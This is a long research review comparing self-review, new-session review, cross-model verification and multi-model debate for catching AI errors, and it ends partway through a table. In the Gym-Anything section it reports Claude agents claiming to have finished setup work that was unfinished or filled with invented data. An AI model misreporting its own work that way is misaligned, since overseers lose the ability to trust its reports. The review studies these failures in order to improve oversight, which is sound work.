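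Telling a model that it had written the code usually moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Giving it more room to reason didn't reliably help. Moving the work into a new conversation did help, and Khullar and colleagues recommend this as a fairly easy fix. They also warn that developers who test a reviewer on a fixed set of other people's code will overestimate how well it reviews its own.

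The bias is not universal. In one test with essays that the models hadn't written, only three of the ten models became more lenient on average when the essay was presented as their own, and the other seven became harsher. The neutral score of 99% is also very high for predicting whether code will pass its tests. The failing changes may have been easy to spot, which would have left a different model almost nothing to find. So these results support using a new session, but provide little evidence about whether a different model would help.

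Khullar and colleagues' results are also in some tension with Tsui's. Tsui found that models had a large blind spot for errors he had inserted into their replies, whereas Khullar and colleagues found little effect from inserting another model's code. The difference may be that Tsui's models had to notice the error unprompted and in mid-reply, while Khullar and colleagues explicitly asked theirs for a rating.

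### A new session

Song tested both remedies on the same material, which makes this the most direct experiment on the question so far. The material was 30 pieces by Claude Opus 4.6, split evenly among Python code, technical tutorials and scripts for talks. Each piece contained five planted errors, including a factual error, a contradiction and an omission. Song ran each of ten review methods three times on every piece, for 900 sessions in all.

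| Reviewer | Sees the original request | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.0% |
| Claude, new session | No | 28.6% |
| Claude, same conversation | Yes | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 24.0% |
| Claude, new session | Yes | 23.8% |
| Claude, same conversation, second review | Yes | 21.7% |

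Moving Claude to a new session raised its score by 1.5 points, from 27.1% to 28.6%, which is well within chance. The gap also depends on which runs are counted. Song dropped one of the three same-conversation runs because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the results file, so nobody could confirm that a model had produced them. Including that run lowers the same-conversation score to 24.5%. The new session's lead comes entirely from its first run, which scored 37.2%, while the other two scored 25.0% and 23.7%.

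Claude did worse still, at 23.8%, in a new session where it could see the original request. This is the fairer comparison with the same-conversation review, where the request was also visible, and it shows no sign that the new session helped. The errors Claude found in a new session also overlapped with those it found in the old conversation about as much as two reviews of the same kind overlapped with each other.

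Khullar and colleagues' results suggest why the new session made so little difference. They found the largest bias when a model judged work it had just produced. Song added the errors after Claude had produced its work, and the review prompt put the altered text in the user's message, even when the review took place in the original conversation. Claude was therefore not reviewing its own mistakes, and there may not have been much bias for a new session to remove.

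Only a second review in the same conversation, at 21.7%, clearly differed from the new-session review. For that second review, Claude was told that something might have been missed and asked to concentrate on parts it hadn't mentioned before. In an earlier report on repeated reviews, Song found 62% more false alarms and no additional real errors. Huang and colleagues' models behaved similarly when pressed to reconsider.

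### A different model

GPT-5.4 had the highest score, but its lead over Claude in a new session was not statistically significant. Stronger evidence comes from the mixed pair, which found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two new sessions of Claude. The 95% confidence interval for this 14-point gain is about 7 to 22 points.

Part of this gain comes from GPT-5.4's greater ability to find errors. GPT-5.4 added 29 errors to the 56 that the first Claude review had matched, while a second Claude review added only 8. But the later Claude reviews were weaker overall, matching 37 and 29 errors in total against 64 for GPT-5.4. About 45% of GPT-5.4's matches were new. If the same share of a later Claude review's matches had been new, it would have added 13 to 17 errors. By this rough calculation, more than half of GPT-5.4's advantage came from finding more errors, and the rest from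 finding different ones.

That fits the lack of a clear difference between the mixed pair and two GPT-5.4 reviews. A company that can afford two reviews would do well to include GPT-5.4, but Song's data don't show whether the other review should come from Claude.

Song measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of errors both found by the number at least one found. The average was 52% for two new sessions of Claude and 59% for two sessions of GPT-5.4, but 46% for one session of each. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest overlap, at 37%. But Flash also found the fewest errors, only 20% when it saw the request, which limits how much its reviews can overlap with any others. On its own, this lightweight model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

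Claude's and GPT-5.4's misses were correlated even though the models come from different developers. Applying the formula for joint misses to Song's counts for this main pair gives a correlation of about 0.31. If their misses had been independent, the two models together would have matched about 96 errors instead of 85. A third review, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, added only two more.

The results also varied with the type of work. On the tutorials, all six outside conditions, including the two with the weak Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored higher than all four with Claude. On code, Claude in a new session came first, with an F1 of 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the errors (40.0% against 36.7%) but raised more false alarms.

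If a model as weak as Flash can review Claude's tutorials better than Claude can, ability alone is not a good explanation. Claude may have trouble reviewing its own prose, or it may be a poor reviewer of tutorials in general. Song had no tutorials by other models to test this.

The scoring could also explain the result. All the material was in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English. The program that matched findings to planted errors looked partly for Korean keywords, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. This probably affected the scores on code less, because a finding that named the exact line counted as a match.

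### What the planted errors leave out

According to Song's logs, Claude planted the errors, so it knew they were errors, at least while planting them. The main reason for wanting a differently trained critic is that the generator may not know it has made a mistake, and these errors are a poor test of that. The sample would not include, for example, a payroll function that ignores the rule for Sunday holidays because Claude never learned the rule.

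The preprint has other weaknesses besides its single author and unverifiable Claude records. It has had no formal peer review. The matching program could credit a review that named the right line but the wrong problem, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. GPT-5.4 ran in a coding tool that could read files on the computer, and nobody recorded which folder it was in. None of its findings mentioned the answer files, but it may still have had access to them.

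Song also looked for the same effect in older public data on whether models detected errors in 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2. Pairing a self-review with a review by Claude 3 Opus caught 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty answers than two self-reviews, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. In this data the gain from a different model was at best very small. The models dated from early 2024, though, and only had to say whether an answer contained an error, not where it was.

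### Where self-review keeps up

A fairer test of self-review uses the generator's real mistakes. In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label images and short texts. GPT-4o or one of five other models then estimated the probability that each label was wrong, and people rechecked the labels rated most likely to be wrong. They rechecked only as many labels as there were errors, so a perfect critic would have caught every error, and no critic could score well simply by flagging more labels.

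GPT-4o made about 283 errors on yes-or-no questions about medical scans, and caught 160 of them when it reviewed its own labels. Picking labels at random caught 85. The five other models caught between 149 and 170, with an average of 158, so replacing GPT-4o with a randomly chosen one of them would have made almost no difference. Most of the prompts showed the critic only the item and its label, so GPT-4o usually reviewed its labels in a fresh context, and any bias from having just given the answer should have been small.

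Other tasks gave a different result. The table compares how many wrong labels GPT-4o and the best of the five outside critics each caught, calculated from Lin and colleagues' counts of false alarms.

| Task | Wrong labels | Random choice | GPT-4o | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in tweets | 967 | 327 | 376 | 512 |
| Models of car in photographs | 778 | 74 | 184 | 264 |
| Emotion in tweets | 586 | 106 | 284 | 287 |
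| Questions about medical scans | 283 | 85 | 160 | 170 |

GPT-4o was barely better than chance at finding its own errors on irony, although it was a competent reviewer on other tasks. It presumably interpreted most of the tweets the same way the second time. A model that has learned to recognize irony differently can fix that in a way a new session can't. The human labels might also be debatable, in which case the best critic may just have been the one whose judgments best matched the annotators'.

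The last column makes outside review look better than it is, because it shows only the best of five critics for each task. On the car photographs, Lin and colleagues also scored every critic by how much of the possible improvement it achieved, averaged over all amounts of human checking. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 71%, GPT-4o reviewing itself scored 61%, and the other four scored between 53% and 58%, so four of the five outside critics did worse than self-review.

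Lin and colleagues suggest that a company choose its critic by testing the candidates on a small sample labelled by people, then using the most accurate model to label and the second most accurate to criticise. They found that this combination consistently worked best. Models that labelled well also tended to criticise well, so if only ability mattered, the most accurate model should have been the best critic of its own labels. The result is one of the few hints in these experiments that using a critic different from the labeller has some value in itself, but the experiments covered only six tasks and used models from 2024 and early 2025.

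### Extra problems, mostly minor

Looking for faults in a large piece of work is harder than judging a single label. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) had Claude agents install and configure software, such as medical imaging programs, so that other AI systems could practise using it. The agents often claimed to have finished when the program was still on its setup screen or contained made-up data. A separate auditing agent therefore inspected screenshots, logs and files, and sent its criticisms back.

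Aggarwal and colleagues compared an audit by the same model with an audit by a different one on ten applications. Both found every critical problem. The different model found an average of 2.1 further problems per application, most of low to moderate severity. In a program for managing medical laboratories, for example, the same model accepted the patient records as realistic. The different model read the script that created them and found that the data was invented, although comments in the script attributed it to public health agencies.

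The fault is real, and finding it took careful checking. But opening a script doesn't necessarily require different training, and the first model might have done it on another attempt. Aggarwal and colleagues don't report how many more problems a repeat audit by the first model would have found. Here too, self-review ran in a separate session with its own instructions, which made it stronger than having a model reread its work at the end of a long conversation.

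### Task, ability and context

These results conflict less than they seem to. A second model has nothing to add when the faults are obvious. Song also tested the reviewers on extreme jumps in crop prices and on the dates of past recessions, and every reviewer got everything right. The critical problems in Aggarwal and colleagues' audits were probably obvious too. A second model also can't add much when every model misses the faults. The gains should be largest on faults that some models have learned to see and others haven't, as with irony in tweets.

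How much of that potential a critic achieves depends on its ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash found different errors than Claude did, but too few, and most of the outside critics were worse than GPT-4o on the car photographs. Researchers have studied verification across model families on a larger scale, and it raises the same problem of choosing a verifier that is both different and good enough.

The third influence is what the critic reads. Aggarwal and colleagues also had an auditor check whether an agent had finished a long task, which raised the success rate from 11.5% to 14.0%, or five more tasks out of 200. They hid the agent's reasoning from the auditor because they had found that it biased the verdict. Song describes an earlier pilot in which reviewers who could see the previous reviewers' conclusions simply agreed with them. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, critics that worked through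 the item themselves usually did better than critics that assessed GPT-4o's written reasoning. Showing a second model the first model's explanation could therefore remove much of the benefit of using a second model.

Hiding the original request is riskier, partly because some faults, like the one in the payroll function, are harder to recognise without it. In Song's experiment, hiding the request raised the scores of both Gemini models by 2 to 3 points and made no difference to GPT-5.4. But Song didn't test these gains for significance, and Flash's gain shrinks to about a point if failed sessions count as zero.

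Giving one model different instructions can also make its reviews less alike. Song had three models inspect two software libraries for security problems, each time as an attacker, a defender or a designer. On average, reviews by the same model in two different roles shared 23% of their findings, and reviews by two models in the same role shared 15%. Nobody checked whether the findings were real, so some of the differences may be false alarms. Still, changing the role costs nothing extra, while a second model can be expensive. Lin and colleagues estimated that labelling 50,000 images would cost about $600 with GPT-4o reviewing its own work, $2,500 with an open model on rented hardware as the critic, and $4,000 with people doing all the work.

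## Judging answers as right or wrong within and across model families

Checking whether a critic has described the right fault is slow and error-prone, so experiments like Song's stay small. Verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" are much easier to score, at least on questions with known answers, so researchers can test hundreds of pairings of generator and verifier. Lu and colleagues ran the largest such comparison, with 37 open models and nine benchmarks. Verifiers helped most with answers from other families and least with their own. This is the best-known evidence for cross-family review, but the models differed greatly in ability, which probably explains part of the result.

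### Verifier gain

A verifier is useful if the answers it accepts are right more often than the generator's answers in general. Lu and colleagues call the difference *verifier gain*:

$$\text{gain} = \text{precision} - A = \frac{A\,t}{A\,t + (1-A)\,f} - A$$

Here $A$ is the generator's accuracy, $t$ is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and $f$ is the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false positive rate).

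In the earlier example, the generator got 60 out of 100 answers right, and the verifier accepted 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The verifier's precision was about 82%, a gain of 22 points over the generator's 60% accuracy. If it accepted 70% of the wrong answers instead, precision would fall to about 66% and the gain to 6 points.

The share of correct verdicts can be misleading on its own. If a generator is right 95% of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer is also right 95% of the time, but its gain is zero.

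### Gains within and across families

The main analysis covers 21 post-trained models from four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, and the "DeepSeek" models built on Qwen. Each verifier saw the question and answer in a new session, with a prompt that presented the answer as a student's work. When a model reviewed its own answer, this setup should have largely avoided the bias that Khullar and colleagues found when models rate their own previous message.

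Self-review produced the smallest gains, review within a family produced slightly larger ones, and cross-family review produced the largest. The paper plots these gains without listing averages, so their order is clearer than their size. The pattern was strongest for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the two most capable families, whose gains from self-review were close to zero.

Models that were better at solving the problems also judged answers more accurately overall. But they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers that they or other models in their family had written than weaker models did, and a slightly smaller share of other families' wrong answers. Song cites a similar observation from CriticBench, a 2024 benchmark, in which weaker models sometimes criticised their own answers better than stronger models did.

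Lu and colleagues then took the three smallest models from each family and measured how similar their solutions were, using a program that converts text into numbers representing its meaning. The more similar a generator and verifier were, the more of the generator's wrong answers the verifier accepted. Across families, the gain also fell as similarity rose, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

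Accurate models may resemble each other simply because they reach the same right answers, so the researchers also measured similarity by the probability that the verifier would assign to the generator's text. They subtracted each generator's average, which largely removes differences between generators. Greater similarity was still associated with more false acceptances, with a slope of 0.459 across families and 0.238 within them. The slope for gain was −0.183 across families and 0.043 within them. This is better evidence that similarity matters in itself, though the analysis doesn't correct for differences in the verifiers' ability.

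### Whether reasoning models have already checked their work

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before they answer. Lu and colleagues hypothesized that these models check themselves along the way, so a further check finds little.

The idea is plausible, since adding "Wait" helped older models correct themselves in Tsui's experiments, and a reasoning model may do something similar unprompted. But a model can write "wait" without checking anything, and it can miss the error when it does check.

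If a model has already corrected most of the errors it can detect by the time it answers, the gap between self-review and outside review is weaker evidence about the effect of training data than it seems. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in its working and catches 60 before it answers. When it reviews the remaining 40, it may catch almost none, because it has already missed them once. An outside model that also catches 60% of errors, independently of the first, would catch 24 of the 40. Without the earlier check, each model would have caught 60 of the 100, so the check creates the gap without any change in either model's training data.

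To help, the outside model must still miss different errors than the generator does. If it missed exactly the same ones, it would catch none of the 40. Self-review may have stopped helping because the generator had already caught every error it could, but that doesn't explain why another model can help. Different training data might explain that, as might different fine-tuning or greater ability.

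Lu and colleagues offer a second explanation, that post-training makes a model's answers more uniform. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, asking it to try again won't help, which explains small gains from repeated attempts. But the gain formula uses only one round of answers and verdicts, so uniform answers would lower the calculated gain only if the model also made the same mistake while checking.

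In a comparison of base and post-trained Qwen models, post-training raised average accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. In both families, it also made verifiers accept more of their own wrong answers and reduced the gain from self-review. The gain from cross-family review rose, especially for Qwen3. The verifiers' pretraining data hadn't changed, so it can't explain that increase. Post-training probably made them better at solving the problems and at following the instructions for checking.

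A more direct test would vary only the amount of reasoning, by having Qwen3 answer in its "non-thinking" mode as well. If self-review is useless mainly because the model already checked its answer while reasoning, it should become useful again when the model answers in this mode. If it stayed useless, the more likely explanation would be that the same gaps in knowledge affect both the answer and the review.

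*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained to check their own solutions became much better at it, and also became good at judging another model's solutions. So a model that is poor at checking its own work may improve with training.

### Unequal partners

Lu and colleagues' models ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and each verifier's cross-family figure is an average over all the generators outside its family. A strong model therefore reviews mostly weaker models' answers when it judges other families, but a strong model's answers when it judges its own answers.

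This affects the gain even if the verifier treats every answer alike. The table applies the gain formula to one verifier that always accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones:

| Generator's accuracy | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 67% | 27 points |
| 60% | 82% | 22 points |
| 80% | 92% | 12 points |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points |

If the verifier answers correctly 90% of the time as a generator and the other families average 60%, cross-family review will appear more than three times as useful as self-review, even without favoritism or shared errors.

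The difference in false acceptances needs another explanation, and *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) offers a plausible one. In that study, 15 models judged one another's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Verifiers caught far fewer of the errors made by strong generators than of those made by weak ones. Strong models' mistakes tend to come at the end of a mostly sound argument, while a weak model may simply get a multiplication wrong. A capable model checking its own answers therefore has less room for improvement and harder errors to find.

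The family labels also hide shared ancestry. In the similarity experiment, nine of the 12 models came from the Qwen line, counting the DeepSeek ones, so 54 of the 108 cross-family pairings matched two models with Qwen ancestry. Lu and colleagues don't report results for these pairings separately from the others. If a shared origin makes errors more alike, the cross-family average understates what an unrelated verifier could add. But if the Qwen pairings did as well as the others, different pretraining would seem less important.

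*PROVE* (2026) raises a similar question about ability. It had models look for invented claims in one another's answers about medical images, and measured how often the verifier rated a faulty answer as more suspect than a sound one. The pooled rate was 82.1% when GPT-5.4 checked other models' answers and 72.6% when models checked their own. But GPT-5.4 scored 80.1% on its own answers, while the other models scored only about 64% to 65% on theirs. The benefit of an outside check therefore seems to come largely from using the best verifier.

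*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares a generator's own verdicts with the consensus of several models from other families. The consensus chose better answers on all seven benchmarks, with either Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V3.2 as the generator. The paper concludes that a model cannot judge its own candidate answers, but the comparison also differs in the number of judges, with several models on one side and one on the other. A fairer test would let the generator check answers as many times as the other models do in total, or use a single outside verifier of similar ability.

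In *Viva La Vida* (2026), AI systems searched for a proof of an open problem in mathematics, and verifiers from different developers reviewed the attempts. In three of 12 reviews, a Gemini model approved a claimed solution that a GPT model rejected. Relying on Gemini alone would have led to three false announcements of a breakthrough. The GPT model was useful here, but it approved nothing in the 12 reviews. A verifier that rejected everything would have done just as well, so we can't tell from this case whether the GPT model would have recognised a correct proof.

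### The same errors for every verifier

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, handled differences between models more carefully. They collected six small open models' wrong answers to questions about medical images and had all six models judge every answer, each time in a new session that didn't reveal which model had given it. Their analysis allowed for some verifiers being more lenient overall and some generators' errors being harder to spot.

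All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high as for comparable errors by other models. At these ratios, a verifier that accepted 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 78% to 93% of its own.

This is the clearest evidence in this group of studies that the match between generator and verifier matters in addition to ability. But it compares the same model with different models and doesn't estimate the effect of sharing a family. The models were also generally poor verifiers. In the main self-review test, they accepted 71% of wrong answers on average and gave the wrong verdict about half the time.

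The effect could arise without self-preference, because a model's own errors come, by definition, from questions it got wrong at least once, while another model's errors may come from questions it can answer easily. Jin and colleagues gave models the questions again but hid their earlier wrong answers, so the models had no proposed answer to defend. In 79% of cases, the new answer was the same mistake or compatible with it. A new session couldn't fix this, because the model misread the image again.

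A better procedure did help the same model. In *MirageCheck*, the model first identifies a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative. It then checks the image for that detail in a session that contains neither answer, and finally decides which answer the observation supports. This reduced false acceptances by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best other method in which the model judged without seeing the proposed answer. Some errors that look like missing knowledge may therefore come from asking too broad a question. For example, a payroll reviewer might do better if asked "How many working days does this function return for May 2027?" than "Is this function correct?"

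Accepting wrong answers also matters more when the verdict guides revision. Jin and colleagues let models review and revise their answers for five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong but approved, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up right.

### Trying again until the verifier accepts

Verifier gain is meant to predict how much accuracy improves if a generator keeps answering until the verifier accepts. The number of attempts matters less than one might expect. Let $s = At+(1-A)f$ be the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt. If every attempt has the same chance of being right, the chance of getting an accepted, right answer within $N$ attempts is

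$$\frac{At}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

For the generator with 60% accuracy and the verifier that accepts 30% of wrong answers, the chance of having accepted a correct answer is 54% after one attempt, 79% after three and almost 82% after nine.

The gain formula pools problems of different difficulty, so it can overstate how much retrying helps. Suppose the generator's 60% accuracy comes from always solving 60 of 100 problems and never solving the other 40. The formula still gives a gain of 22 points, but retrying can't improve accuracy. If the generator instead solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, unlimited attempts would raise its accuracy to about 76%, a gain of 16 points. The formula measures how much accuracy improves among accepted answers when the system may leave the other problems unanswered.

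*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses a more realistic model, in which the generator's chance of success and the verifier's error rates can vary from task to task. It also shows that false acceptances can lower the success rate by at most the number of attempts multiplied by the average false positive rate. With five attempts and a verifier that accepts 2% of wrong answers, the loss is at most 10 percentage points. When there are only a few attempts, a verifier that rarely accepts wrong answers therefore works almost as well as one that never does, but when there are very many, its errors limit the success rate.

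The same analysis also covers using the second model to generate answers. If the first model never solves a problem, a verifier has no correct answer to accept, but a second generator might produce one. Under the paper's assumptions, the benefit of splitting attempts evenly between two models stays the same or shrinks as their chances of success become more correlated. If a company's main model keeps getting the Sunday holiday rule wrong, asking a second model to write the payroll function may be more useful than asking it to reject each faulty version.

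Lu and colleagues tested their formula with real repeated attempts. The 12 smaller models tried each problem up to nine times and kept the last answer if the verifier rejected them all. Self-review again gave the smallest improvement, so the ranking of the three settings doesn't depend on unlimited attempts. The exact size of the gain is less certain, especially for the larger models.

Zhou and colleagues drew 64 answers to each problem, calculated the share of right answers among those the verifier accepted, and averaged that share across problems instead of pooling the problems. With GPT-4o as the verifier, the gap between two Gemma 2 generators, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, shrank by 75.7%, so a good verifier can make up for much of a generator's weakness. But GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, particularly with strong generators and on very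 easy or very hard problems.

### What is easy to verify

Lu and colleagues found that the benefit of verification varied greatly by task. Verification helped most on school and competition mathematics, Sudoku, and logic puzzles that ask for values satisfying a list of conditions, and less on commonsense questions, academic subjects and matrix multiplication.

A finished Sudoku is easy to check because a verifier can look for repeated numbers. Checking a matrix product usually means calculating it again, and checking a fact usually requires knowing it. Verifiers from every group were less useful on factual questions. This is a difficulty for the argument for differently trained critics, since different data should supply missing facts. Perhaps the models' training text covered much the same facts, or the outside verifiers were too weak to know the rarer ones.

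*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models were often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks, in multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems.

The FindTheFlaws datasets of Recchia and colleagues test verdicts on longer work. For a set of graduate-level science questions, experts wrote 191 flawed solutions to set beside 191 correct ones. Counting "correct" as the positive verdict, the best model's F1 was 79.9%, only 13.2 points above the 66.7% that a verifier would score by accepting every solution. The best model correctly identified the first error in 69.1% of the flawed solutions. OpenAI's o3, when it could compare the correct and flawed versions, matched the experts on 78.5%. So models missed some errors that they could recognise when given the correct solution.

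The best model had an F1 of 93.7% on medical questions chosen to be difficult, compared with 54.8% for a single clinician. Only o3 came close to the human expert at identifying errors in solutions about Lojban, a constructed language with a strictly logical grammar. Lojban makes up a tiny part of most training data, so weak knowledge of it is unsurprising, although o3's success could come from its reasoning as much as from its training data.

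None of these tests compares a model's verdicts on its own work with its verdicts on other models' work, but they show that the best outside verifier depends on the subject. Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini swapped ranks between programming and science when they had to explain the errors. On a small set of legal questions, the Claude models and o3 did best, and o3-mini did unusually badly. A Claude model judged whether the explanations matched the experts', which may have favored some styles of explanation. A strong record on science questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will be a good verifier for payroll law.

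## Panels of different models that discuss an answer

In panel debate, models read one another's answers and then revise their own, so each model both generates and critiques answers, whereas a verifier can reject an answer without providing a better one. If differently trained models make different mistakes, a mixed panel should correct more of them than a panel of copies of one model. A panel's advantage over a single answer may not come from the discussion, though, because a vote over several answers usually beats a single answer even without it.

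### The protocol

Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the standard protocol in 2023. In the first round, each member answers alone. In the second, each member sees the question again with the other members' answers and reasoning, and keeps or changes its answer. The panel can repeat the second round, and the most common final answer becomes the panel's answer.

Suppose three models are asked for the number of paid working days in May 2027, when the 1 May holiday falls on a Saturday. Model A answers 21, which is right. Models B and C subtract the holiday and answer 20. A vote now would produce the wrong answer. In the second round, B and C may read A's reasoning and correct themselves, or A may see that the other two disagree and switch to 20.

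Du and colleagues reported gains over a single answer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. But three panel members produce nine answers over three rounds, so a fairer baseline is *self-consistency*, which means asking one model the same question nine times, with no discussion, and taking the most common answer.

When all the members are copies of one model, discussion rarely beats that vote. In 2024, Andries Smit and colleagues found no reliable advantage for discussion on medical questions. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five panel protocols on nine benchmarks. With GPT-4o-mini, a vote beat Du's protocol on six of the seven benchmarks that allow voting, including MMLU, a general knowledge exam (82.1% against 74.7%). Some of that gap may come from the prompts, because the model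 was told to think step by step for the vote but not in Du's protocol. Adding that instruction improved the panels too.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) matched the two methods more closely. For each of 23 open models, it compared a three-round discussion among three copies of the model with a vote over nine of the model's independent answers. Each test had 100 questions.

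| Task | One answer | Panel of copies | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic subjects | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Everyday knowledge | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

The panel beat a single answer on every task except arithmetic, where there was little room to improve. But the vote did about as well as the panel on the first three tasks and significantly better on everyday knowledge. The panel also used 3.4 times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write), mostly because each member rereads the others' reasoning in every round.

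### Why discussion adds so little

In 2025, Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Yixuan Li offered a mathematical explanation. They modelled panel debate as a *martingale*, a process whose expected next value equals its present one. If $p_t$ is the share of members with the right answer after round $t$, then

$$E[p_{t+1} \mid p_t] = p_t$$

Members may change their minds, but on average they move towards the right answer no more than away from it.

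A panel whose members copy one another can be less accurate than a majority vote. Suppose five members are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another. A majority vote is then right 68% of the time. If the members instead copy one another at random until they all agree, the final answer is right only 60% of the time, because each member's first answer is equally likely to become the final one. If everyone adopts the majority's answer, the panel is as accurate as a vote but uses more computation. To beat the vote, members have to recognise when a minority has the better argument.

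Real panels do better than random copying. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, members corrected a wrong answer in 7.6% of cases and abandoned a right one in 4.0%. This doesn't show that they were weighing the arguments, because members that simply followed the majority would also make more helpful changes than harmful ones, as long as the majority was usually right.

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how shallow the discussion can be. Three copies of a model were asked to name the feeling of someone having fun. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading each other's answers, all three switched, which made "laughter" the majority answer even though none of the copies had given a new argument for it.

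Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effect of reading other answers from the effect of having another try. Each panel had ten copies of a small model, ran for three rounds and ended with a vote. In one condition, each copy read the other nine answers. In another, it received the same instruction to revise but saw only its own answer. In a third, it read reasoning about unrelated problems. The table gives the results on school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers.

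| Model | Reads the other answers | Reads about unrelated problems | Revises alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |

None of the models benefited from reading relevant answers, and two did significantly worse. Qwen did better after reading about different problems than after reading about the one it was solving. Some of the unrelated reasoning may have contained useful arithmetic. Revising alone helped much more here than in Huang and colleagues' tests of self-review, perhaps because the first prompt limited the models to four lines of working.

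Discussion also made the copies agree more. After three rounds, 83.5% of the Qwen copies gave the panel's most common answer, compared with 73.0% when they revised alone. For Llama, the figures were 67.6% and 46.5%. Some correct minority answers disappeared. After discussion, at least one of the ten Llama copies had the right answer on 48.7% of the problems, compared with 54.7% when they worked alone.

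The study reports that members adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time. This figure, from Qwen on a set of hard academic questions, probably overstates conformity because about 87% of the copies had already given the most common answer before they read anything, and the measure seems to include members that kept it. The rise in agreement is better evidence that members influence each other.

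With Ministral, by contrast, agreement on the mathematics problems fell after members read each other's responses, and members that started with the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time. The extra text seems to have confused the model more than it persuaded it.

Conformity can't be the whole explanation, because a panel's members may all start with wrong answers. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65 of them, the members had reinforced one another's mistaken assumptions. In another 17, a member had produced the right answer but the final step didn't select it. In at most 18, a member gave up a correct answer to join the others. Copies of one model that never learned the rule about Saturday holidays will confirm each other's wrong answer of 20, however carefully they read. A differently trained member should prevent this kind of failure.

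### Failures that have nothing to do with the discussion

A panel can also fail because the record of its debate, which grows with every round, exceeds the amount of text a model can take in at once. Ferreira and colleagues found that five models that reason at length were returning empty final answers for this reason, and the scoring program had counted these as wrong. The panels of copies initially scored 1.8 percentage points below voting, but the gap fell to 0.06 points after the researchers reran the affected tests with a higher text limit.

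Bertalanič and Fortuna had a similar problem with answer length. A limit of 350 tokens cut off 82% of Ministral's final answers on the academic questions before they gave a result, and discussion scored 26.3 points lower than working alone. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the difference was 3.3 points. They kept the shorter limit for the mathematics problems, where it cut off hardly any answers.

These errors lower the scores for discussion but hardly affect voting, because independent answers don't get longer as the panel grows. Earlier studies that didn't check for them may have underestimated panels. The corrected results still show no advantage over voting for panels of copies of the same model.

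### The case for mixing models

Zhang and colleagues thought that panels needed members with different strengths. Their only change to four of the protocols was to choose at random between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B each time a member had to write something. This swaps whole models, so training data, size and post-training all change together. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The last two columns are differences in percentage points.

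| Protocol | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama only | Mixed | Mixed against the average of the two | Mixed against the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du's protocol | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% | +4.6 | +2.4 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% | +5.8 | +2.3 |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% | +2.9 | +0.3 |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% | +2.0 | −1.7 |

Zhang and colleagues report that mixed panels made relative gains of 6.4%, 8.2%, 4.0% and 2.7% under four protocols, compared with the average of the two single-model panels. A mixed panel can beat that average just by relying on its better member. Compared with the better single-model panel, the mixed panel still gained more than two points under two protocols, hardly changed under another and did worse under the fourth.

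The gains in the first two rows are evidence that mixing models helps. The mixed panels did well on questions that only one of the two single-model panels had answered correctly, which is consistent with each model filling gaps in the other's knowledge. They did poorly on questions that both single-model panels had got wrong.

Li and colleagues compared mixed panels with the best single-model panel. They used three text models and three models that can also read images, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested three protocols: Du's, one in which members argued for opposite sides, and one in which each member used a different method of reasoning.

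| Protocol | Material | Worst single-model panel | Best single-model panel | Mixed panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du's protocol | Text | 63.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
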